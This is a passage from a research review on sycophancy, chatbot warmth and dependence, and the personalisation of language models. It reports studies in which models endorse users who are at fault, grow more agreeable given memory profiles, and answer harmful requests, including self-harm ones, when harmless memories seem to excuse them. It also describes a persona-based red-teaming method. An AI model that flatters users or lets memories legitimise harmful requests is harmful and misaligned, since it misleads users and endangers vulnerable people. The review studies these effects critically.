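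To find out whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips, and chose between four answers to each. One was a standard answer from a Llama model. The researchers had selected the other three to differ in values, with two taking opposite sides and one balanced. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression").

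People's preferences in every country centred on balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. The answers of 21 models varied less. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably widen the range of values, since different wording can express the same values. A language model classified the answers, with 80–91% accuracy on examples the researchers had labelled.

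Their remedy is to have one model write all four answers together, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". Each answer then depends on the ones before it, so a second secular answer becomes less likely. This method, which they call negatively correlated sampling, raised the coverage of traditional values to 60% and of survival values to 53%.

The researchers also tested whether models could learn from the more varied answers. For each opening prompt from PRISM, a language model picked the answer closest to one chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained two Llama models on these choices using SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained models beat their starting versions on that value only about half the time. With the more varied answers, they won about 70–90% of the time. The same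 automatic judge labelled the training data and scored the results, and it focused on the chosen value far more narrowly than a person would. The experiment therefore shows that varied answers make a preference learnable, but it doesn't show whether users would like the resulting model better.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can study how they disagree. The method still relies on a model to represent diverse values, so it misses any view that the model leaves out.

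### One conversation with an agreeable assistant

Even a model that gave each person exactly the answers they preferred might not be good for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested this with advice about personal conflicts.

They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people replying on Reddit and in advice columns endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of actions in a set of statements about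 potentially harmful behaviour, such as lying or forging a signature.

The paper summarises these results as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. For the advice requests and harmful actions, the rates leave out answers that took no explicit position, which were the majority. A typical model took a clear position on 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The models were still more agreeable than people when the researchers counted the answers without a clear position in different ways. A 2025 preprint of the study dates the tests to March–August 2025, so they don't cover the latest models.

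Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read one reply, which either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as justified or as unjustified. These are the differences on seven-point scales between people who got the agreeable version and people who got the critical one:

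| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three questions, about apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Neither a warm tone nor the label changed these effects. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

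Participants also preferred the agreeable version. In the live chat, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8–9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". According to the preprint, people who talked to the critical version described it that way about as often, so agreement apparently didn't make the advice seem biased.

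In the live experiment, nobody knew who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, but the critical chatbot told everyone that they had behaved badly. Some of them probably hadn't, and the agreeable version gave those people the better verdict. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as support, so the results don't show whether agreement made people stubborn or criticism made them sorry. They measured what participants intended to do, and didn't follow up to see who apologised.

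### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the neutral comparison and ran a longer trial. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics chosen because easy approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

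Compared with people who used the neutral version, those who used the agreeable one felt better understood by the chatbot and found it more helpful. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70). The researchers preregistered this last measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

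The agreeable version had no clear effect on many other outcomes. People who used it spent about as much time with others, and felt about as well understood by them, as people who used the neutral version. They were no less humble about their own opinions, did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, and had similar emotional well-being. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeable version did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral version did, or consider that person's perspective less.

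That last result suggests that part of the effect found by Cheng and colleagues came from criticism rather than agreement. But the two studies measured different things, and a person can refuse to apologise without blaming the other side more than before.

### Four weeks with a warm assistant

A chatbot can also win approval by acting like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They had 2,028 British adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model more or less "relationship-seeking" by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, at five strengths. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in a bond with the user, while the least was cold and formal.

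On a 100-point scale, participants in the first session rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the advantage had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the others more. Moderately warm versions were the most popular, and the warmest put some people off.

Participants with relationship-seeking versions, however, reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in AI companionship. Across all versions, 23% of participants liked the model less over time but grew sadder to leave it, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

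These signs of attachment came with no measurable change in health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being into one score, and questionnaires on loneliness and social contact into another. The warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on the first score and 0.04 on the second, with margins of error of about 0.05 and 0.06. A sizeable average benefit or harm over four weeks is therefore unlikely, but the trial was too small to detect rare harm.

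The behavioural results were also mixed. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions, but on average it did not clearly differ between warm and cold ones. Giving the model access to earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more for health. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics. Those who discussed emotions ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse. They were no worse off than another group who had talked to the model only once, whereas the people who discussed politics had improved relative to that group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful rather than done direct harm. However, they did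 not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite other studies of similar length that found no effect on well-being. In one, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people willingly took a chatbot's advice about their lives, but their well-being did not improve.

### What users notice and what they value

Some people notice when a chatbot is too agreeable, but they don't object to every form of agreeableness. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people in three samples read conversations between a user and a chatbot, then rate the chatbot. Their answers pointed to three components of sycophancy: uncritical agreement (supporting whatever the user thinks), obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation). In the last two samples, readers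 rated a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic as much more sycophantic than one instructed to challenge the user.

The table shows how strongly each component was correlated with other opinions of the chatbot in those two samples.

| Component | Seems empathetic | Can be trusted | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 |
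| Excitement | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 |

Readers disliked flattery but did not trust a chatbot less for agreeing uncritically. If users respond similarly, a company that relies on their complaints could remove the compliments and leave the bad advice. However, these readers were judging other people's conversations. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the advice was about the participants themselves, and they trusted the agreeable replies more.

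*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had tested the chatbot by proposing a business idea they knew to be bad, or by asking the same question with a different slant. Others compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini. To get franker answers, people told ChatGPT to challenge them, or worded questions without revealing the answer they hoped for. Some skipped over the compliments, and others switched to a different chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

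Other users valued the validation, especially people dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives. Using word lists, Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9% was negative. This method can easily misclassify sarcasm, and people who post about ChatGPT are not typical users. The discussion also took place while many people were protesting against the loss of GPT-4o. It is therefore good evidence that both views exist, but not of how common they are.

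To measure preferences directly, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots for three turns each and pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, well above the 33% expected by chance, but nearly half chose a neutral or challenging one. People who preferred the agreeable chatbot tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

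### Ratings now and welfare later

These trials show that users' immediate approval can be a poor guide to their later welfare. Developers usually collect comparisons for RLHF during single conversations, when warmth appeals most. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a developer relying on the first session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of relationship-seeking versions almost threefold.

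Companies could avoid rewarding warmth for its own sake by asking users about helpfulness instead of enjoyment, since participants in that month-long trial rated warm and cold versions as equally helpful throughout. This may not work for agreement, because agreeable chatbots scored higher for helpfulness in the three-week trial and for quality in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. People who want to hear that they were right may sincerely find it helpful to be told so.

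After four weeks, people still found the warm versions more engaging and wanted more AI companionship, although their health was no better, so waiting longer before asking users is not enough either. A company that rewarded its model for bringing users back could therefore favour warmth even if it measured returns over a month. To find out whether users benefit, it would have to measure something other than approval or use, such as loneliness or whether a conflict was resolved.

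None of these studies trained a model on its participants' ratings. The researchers controlled the chatbots' behavior with instructions or by altering their activations. The studies therefore show what behavior people approve of and some of its later effects on them, but not how far RLHF would push a model toward that behavior.

These studies are also short. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues each took one sitting, and the longer trials lasted three and four weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, though the researchers adjusted for this statistically. They also didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so people who were already losing touch with friends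 may have turned to a chatbot because of it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) adds that the amount of use alone can't explain the effects, because users and chatbots influence each other's behaviour.

A year-long randomised trial would be more convincing, but researchers would struggle to find people for the comparison group who didn't already use chatbots in this way. A third of the British adults in the four-week trial had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before it began.

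## Tests of personalised models

Personalisation adapts a model's behaviour to an individual through training, stored memory or a profile, so a company can give users different answers instead of looking for one that suits most of them. This could free users from other people's preferences, but it also gives the model information about what each user would like to hear. In tests so far, personalisation has improved predictions of what real people prefer by only a percentage point or two. Its effects on agreement with users and on harmful answers are often larger.

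### Three ways to personalise

The simplest way to personalise a model is to put information about the user into the prompt. This can be a short profile, or passages that a search program retrieves from the user's earlier conversations. The model's weights stay the same, so a company can add a new user immediately and correct a mistake by editing text. But the company has to summarise long histories to fit them into the prompt. Gârbacea also notes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a prompt changes a model's surface behaviour more easily than its reasoning.

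A company can also condition the reward model on the user, so that the same answer gets different scores for different people. It can then use the scores to choose between candidate answers, or to train a policy that also receives information about the user, as Jin and colleagues did with written personas.

The third way is to give each user separate weights. A full copy of the model for everyone would cost far too much, so developers add a small set of personal weights, called an adapter, to a shared model. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters from one graphics processor, so computing power may not be the main obstacle. Getting enough data from each user is harder. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Adapts to Any* that weights trained from scratch on a handful of one person's choices will fit chance patterns in those choices.

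### Inferring what a user wants from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, take the second route. Their reward model has an extra input z, a short list of numbers that represents whatever makes this user's preferences different. Nobody observes z, which is why statisticians call it a latent variable. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

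P(A beats B | z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z))

A second network, the encoder, infers z from comparisons the user has already made. It reads each pair of answers together with the user's choice, combines them, and outputs a probability distribution q(z | choices). The researchers train the encoder and the reward model together to maximise the average of

log σ(r(x, winner, z) − r(x, loser, z)) − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

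with z drawn from the encoder's distribution. The first term favours values of z that predict the user's choices well. The second is a KL divergence again, but here it measures how far the encoder's estimate has moved from p(z), a starting distribution shared by all users. It discourages the encoder from reading too much into a few choices.

Suppose half of all users like detailed answers, the other half like brief ones, and everyone picks the kind they like 88% of the time. Each kind then wins half its comparisons in the pooled data, so a reward model trained on that data scores them equally. But if a user picks a detailed answer once, the chance that they like detail rises from 50% to 88%, and a second such choice raises it to 98%. One choice of each kind leaves it at 50%. Variational preference learning makes the same sort of inference without predefined groups.

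Comparisons between answers don't fix the scale of the rewards, so one user's scores might span 100 points and another's only two. A policy trained on both would mostly serve the first user. To avoid this, Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to another, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is a Borda count for a single user, and it also loses some information about how much the user cares.

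The other problem is deciding which comparisons to ask for. The researchers choose those whose results should be most informative about z. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many comparisons.

For language models, Poddar and colleagues tested only the reward model. They took answers already rated separately for helpfulness and honesty, and invented two users, one who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about honesty. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, an ordinary reward model predicted these users' choices correctly 47% of the time, while the new method was right 76% of the time after seeing two to eight earlier choices. With four invented users and the much smaller GPT-2, the ordinary model was right 53% of the time and the new method 61%.

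The researchers removed the pairs on which all the invented users agreed or were undecided. This is a sensible way to test whether the method can tell users apart, but it excludes the shared preferences that an ordinary reward model captures well. It also makes the gain look much larger than it would be for people who mostly agree.

### Learning how to adapt

Cai and colleagues tried to make personal weights work with little data. Their method, meta reward modelling, gives user i the reward

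rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ · φ₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ · φ₂(x, y)

The base functions φ₁ and φ₂ are the same for everyone, so the method has to learn only two numbers about each person. It starts from shared weights w₀ and takes one step towards the user's own choices:

wᵢ = w₀ − α · (gradient of user i's loss at w₀)

During training, the method takes this step with a tenth of a user's data, measures the loss on the rest, and adjusts w₀ and the base functions to reduce that loss. Unlike ordinary training, this optimises the weights to predict well after a small adjustment rather than as they are, which is what a new user needs.

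Some people are harder to predict than others, so the researchers give more weight to users with higher loss. They multiply each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where σ is the sigmoid function, τ is a threshold and γ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. With γ at 0.5, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below gets 0.27.

The method was tested on 1,287 participants in PRISM, who had about six conversations each, and on 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often each reward model predicted people's choices.

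| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit summaries (up to 100 examples each) |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| Personal weights without meta-learning (LoRe) | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta reward modelling | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Meta reward modelling, newer base model | 65.3% | 69.6% |

Variational preference learning had a large advantage with invented users, but it disappeared with real ones. Meta reward modelling did best, but its highest score on PRISM was a gain of only about one more correct prediction in every 110, and nearly half of that gain came from the newer base model. PRISM participants' ratings are inconsistent, which also limits how well any method can do.

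The method was right only about 38% of the time for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst, which is less often than a coin toss. Some of this must be bad luck, because each person supplied only about three test conversations and the researchers chose the worst tenth using those same test results. Giving extra weight to hard-to-predict users barely helped, since the figure was still above 37% without it.

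### Profiles, memories and sycophancy

Putting information about a user in the prompt avoids the need to train on their choices, but the model may use that information to agree with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real histories. Over two weeks, 38 American students made an average of 90 requests each to a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with no history, with a participant's history, or with a memory profile. They adapted Cheng and colleagues' test, in which a language model checks whether the advice tells the user they did anything wrong.

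Excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini when the models were given memory profiles. Llama 4 Scout did not change significantly with a profile, but its agreement rose by 25% with the full history. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. This may be because OpenAI had begun to train against sycophancy with GPT-5, but a sample of 38 people can also miss a modest effect.

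Jain and colleagues also had two models explain political topics, and asked participants how closely the explanations reflected their own views. Personal history brought the explanations closer to a participant's views only when the model had correctly inferred the participant's politics. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants, and Claude's for 45%.

More agreement is not always worse, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. They wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person, and sent them to 14 models. Before the message, the model saw nothing, a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, or both. These are the changes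 in the rate of inappropriate agreement compared with seeing nothing:

| What came before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of a different person | Close to zero |
| Long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | −1.45 |
| Conversation with an invented person, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matching profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then that person's conversation | +3.53 |
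| Matching profile immediately before the message | +6.97 |

Results from the control, a mismatched profile, suggest that models did not agree more just because the prompt contained a biography. The matching profile increased agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). However, the researchers had written each message for the person in the matching profile, so the two fitted together unusually well. An ordinary request will often have little to do with what a chatbot has stored about the user.

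Personal conversations raised agreement even when they came from someone other than the user. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more agreeable after synthetic conversations that belonged to none of the participants. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question, so where a company puts the profile in the prompt affects safety.

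Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked whether people preferred validating answers in training data. People chose the more validating of two answers more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, but by only 1.5 in Community Alignment. When a user made an invalid moral claim, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less validating one. A reward model for an individual could learn either tendency, depending on how the company collects that person's choices.

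### What PRISK measures

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with a framework called PRISK. They separated the effects of a profile, which listed traits such as age, health, mood and preferences, from those of retrieved memories. PRISK scores three things: whether a model keeps irrelevant personal details out of an answer, how many of the options useful to this user it mentions, and whether it resists sycophancy. Higher scores are better, and these are averages over the 13 models:

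| | No context | Memories | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps out irrelevant details | 100.0 | 95.4 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
| Mentions useful options | 81.3 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Resists sycophancy | 86.9 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

Profiles caused more harm than memories on every measure. In the irrelevance test, models worked a user's job or mood into answers to factual questions, and accuracy on standard questions fell by up to 4.3%. Models also left out different useful options depending on traits such as the user's gender, age and physical health.

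Some of these declines follow from the way the test works. A model that has no profile can't mention one, so it automatically gets a perfect score. For sycophancy, the judge compared each personalised answer with a general one and marked it down for drifting towards the user's preferences. On a matter of taste, that drift may be what the user asked for. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of answers changed to the opposite side. This shows that models follow profiles, but not that they are wrong to do so.

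The test on Reddit conflicts is easier to interpret because the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with such posters 67.5% of the time, and adding a profile raised that by another 19.5%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a much smaller average effect with their stricter definition, so personalisation probably increases misplaced agreement, but by far less than PRISK's averages suggest.

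### When harmless memories excuse harmful requests

Personal information can also make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests to models with and without memories of a user. The memories came from ordinary conversations about work, hobbies and plans, with nothing planted in them. In one example, an assistant with memories of a user's hiking trips interprets a dangerous request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. The researchers call this intent legitimation, because the memory supplies an innocent reason for the request.

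Five models were each tested with five memory systems. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memories and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with them, depending on the system. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9.0% to as much as 30.9%. For requests about self-harm, its rate rose from 1% to at least 20% with every memory system. GPT-4o-mini's rate changed least, from 23.1% to between 26.8% and 29.7%.

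To find out which memories mattered, Guo and colleagues added memories of harmless conversations on one theme, such as money trouble or loneliness. Harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. In one model, memories also moved the internal activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones. Both results support the explanation that the model misinterprets the user's purpose over the simpler one that a longer prompt weakens the effect of its safety training.

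When the researchers reworded the requests to suit each invented user, harmful answers increased most for Deborah, who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and least for Evan, who mostly talked about his daily routine. Williams and colleagues had trained a model on ratings that rewarded it for treating vulnerable users worse, but here the memories alone increased harmful answers, without any such training.

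### Safer but less faithful to the persona

A persona is an instruction to speak as a certain kind of person. Following one is often harmless, and refusing can be disrespectful, for example when a religious user wants an argument from within their faith. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *When Personas Become Harmful*, studied cases where a legitimate viewpoint turns into contempt for other people. They had GPT-4.1 repeatedly revise controversial topics and personas to try to make GPT-4o-mini produce a harmful answer. This worked for 47% of topics from a debate site and 55% of topics from the news.

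A language model then rewrote the harmful answers to follow principles endorsed by UNESCO, such as human rights and respect for diversity. The researchers fine-tuned five open models on the rewrites and scored them from 0 to 1 for harm and for faithfulness to the persona.

| Model | Harm | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.619 → 0.369 | 0.809 → 0.728 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.647 → 0.394 | 0.816 → 0.769 |
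| Llama3.1-8B | 0.574 → 0.251 | 0.789 → 0.671 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.420 → 0.268 | 0.639 → 0.649 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.616 → 0.245 | 0.842 → 0.635 |

Four of the five models became safer partly by departing from the persona. This is not always a fault, because one persona leads a paramilitary group and regards dissent as treason, and a model can hardly be completely faithful to him without saying something harmful. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose harm score fell by more than a third while its faithfulness rose slightly, so the two goals do not always conflict.

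GPT-4.1 had made the personas more extreme, so the harm scores are weak evidence about ordinary custom instructions. The scores also came from automatic judges. When three people checked a sample, they agreed with 93% of the judge's "harmful" labels, but they also rated as harmful 24% of the persona answers that the judge had labelled safe.

### When knowing the user makes an answer safer

A user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask a chatbot which painkiller to buy for a sore back. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for many adults, but it can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin. A model that has a record of the prescription can warn the user, while a model without one has to ask, list every exception or risk suggesting something harmful. The tenant whose landlord kept the deposit would also benefit if the chatbot already had a record that they lived in Leeds.

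*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists knowledge of a user's medical history and legal jurisdiction among the benefits of personalisation, but argues for these benefits without testing them. Most of the tests above could not have found them either. The memories in PRISK, for example, deliberately exclude any information that would help to answer the question. Guo and colleagues used only requests that a model should refuse whoever is asking. Even so, four of the five memory systems reduced the number of harmful answers GPT-4o-mini gave about abuse.

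The nearest direct test concerns offensive language. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, estimated what each PRISM participant found offensive from their ratings of earlier answers. They then tried seven ways of adjusting Llama-3.1-8B without retraining it, and measured how far its answers were from the participant's favourite answer on six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats. All seven reduced the distance, by 28% to 47%.

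The best method added safety instructions and examples to the prompt, but part of its effect came from making the language milder for everyone, not from personalisation. It also reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test. Methods that steered the model's activations or chose between finished answers had smaller effects, but these were more concentrated on what each person disliked. The benefit varied between demographic groups, and in one case the adjustment made the match worse.

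The estimate of what offends someone is also crude. It is an average of the toxicity of the answers they saw, with more weight on those they disliked:

sensitivity = Σ(dislike × toxicity) / Σ(dislike), where dislike = 1 − rating/100

If a person rated everything the same, their score would depend only on which answers the models happened to write. Diaconescu and colleagues therefore describe the score as a proxy.

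A test of medical safety could ask a model the same question with no health information about the user, with a relevant condition, and with an irrelevant one. A good model would become more careful only when the condition is relevant. It would also have to recognise when health information is an excuse for a harmful request. A remembered illness should make advice about painkillers stricter, but it might also make a request for a dangerous dose look legitimate.

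### Why scale sharpens the conflict

A company with 100 million users can have plenty of feedback in total but very little about any one person. Suppose each user makes six comparisons between an agreeable answer and a critical one, and nobody prefers either kind. About one user in 64, or 1.6 million people, will pick the agreeable answer all six times by chance. A reward model fitted only to one of these users' choices would predict that the user always prefers agreement.

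Both methods described above limit this error by starting from what users have in common. But this also pulls the model's estimate of a user's preferences towards the average when those preferences really are unusual. If most users don't want blunt criticism, the model needs more evidence from a user who does before it will criticise them bluntly.

Nobody can review so many rewards individually. At five minutes each, checking them once would take more than 4,000 people a working year, and the rewards would change as new feedback arrived. If one reward in 10,000 learned to favour dangerous advice, 10,000 users would be affected. An auditor who checked 1,000 rewards at random would find no bad ones about 90% of the time. Even if the safety score of those users' answers fell from 9 to 1 on a ten-point scale, the company's average safety score would drop by only 0.0008.

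When all users share one reward model, reviewers can at least examine the scores that everyone's answers depend on. Personalisation spreads the possible failures over many users and makes each one harder to find. If those failures are concentrated among people like Deborah, auditors would do better to check such users than to sample at random.

### Where personalisation should stop

Kirk and colleagues propose allowing personalisation within three levels of rules, where a lower level cannot override a higher one. The highest level is the law, which forbids, for example, child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own limits, so one might allow a model with far-right or far-left values and another only centrist ones. Users decide the rest, such as reading level, style and what the model remembers.

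Gârbacea argues more strongly for personalisation because she thinks pooling preferences serves an average user who may not exist. She would let users control style, tone and level of detail, require safeguards for sensitive subjects and vulnerable people, and keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone.

The two positions are close, but Kirk and colleagues justify the limits by who has the authority to decide, whereas Gârbacea justifies them mainly by whom a behaviour affects. Her distinction is hard to apply to sycophancy, which can affect other people even though it looks like a matter of tone that concerns only the user. In the trials by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic agreement made people less willing to repair a conflict with somebody else.

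Gârbacea says that personalisation would help minorities without making answers worse for the majority, citing improvements of 15–30% on a benchmark for personalised writing. But imitating how someone writes is different from knowing which answer they would prefer, and Cai and colleagues found gains of one or two points on the preference task with real people. The benefits may be larger for format and reading level, which users can state, than for preferences that a model has to infer.

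Some critics would reject even personalisation with limits. Gârbacea presents their argument that a system which learns what persuades a particular person is inherently dangerous. She replies that imposing majority preferences on everyone is also manipulative, and that the harms of refusing personalisation are certain while its risks are manageable. Her first point is partly fair, but a model that is bland for everyone cannot exploit one person's grief. Her claim that the risks are manageable depends on safeguards that researchers have only begun to test.

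Other critics worry that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea answers that developers should model them in more detail, separating lasting tastes from passing moods. But this requires collecting more data about each person, which increases the privacy risk that she and Kirk et al. both describe.

The limits can also be criticised from the opposite side. Personalisation is supposed to stop a few developers from choosing everybody's values, but the second level of Kirk and colleagues' scheme returns much of that choice to them. Shen and colleagues use UNESCO's principles as common ground because 194 member states recognise them. They accept that critics may still see liberal democratic values in the principles, and that what counts as harmful is debatable. People can agree on broad principles partly because difficult cases are settled only when the principles are applied, and in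 this experiment a language model applied them.

### Whether the limits can be enforced

Few laws forbid a chatbot to tell someone that they were right to lie to a friend, so companies set the rules for much of the behaviour in these tests. Those companies may profit when users feel understood, and Kirk and colleagues themselves list profit among the motives behind company rules. A company also cannot enforce its limits on someone who runs and retrains an open model on their own computer.

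*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier preprint by Kirk and colleagues, identified two unsolved problems: how to learn from individual feedback in a product the size of ChatGPT, and how to implement and enforce the three levels of rules. The later experiments partly address enforcement. Guo and colleagues had the system look for memories that might excuse a request, then add a reminder not to use them that way. With one memory system, this lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the 23.1% it had without memory. With another, the rate fell from 29.7% to 24.1%, but the model became clearly worse at answering questions about what it remembered.

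Wang and colleagues asked models to consider whether the personal information was necessary before they answered. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for keeping out irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The instruction was less effective against sycophancy, in which what a model knows about a user influences its opinion. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for avoiding sycophancy rose only from 14.9 to 34.0, compared with 99.8 when it had no personal information.

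The profiles in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment made models less likely to correct false statements, even though they did not ask for false statements. The researchers also cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate. A company that lets users personalise tone but not facts therefore can't assume that a setting meant for style will affect only style.

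Shen and colleagues tried giving users direct control over two settings, safety and faithfulness to the persona, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In most of their models, the answers followed both settings fairly well, but Llama3.1-8B hardly responded to the safety setting. Users can choose the lowest level of safety, though the researchers argue that this produces nothing worse than the original model would with the same persona. They suggest that whoever runs the model could fix the safety setting at a medium or high level so that users can't change it.

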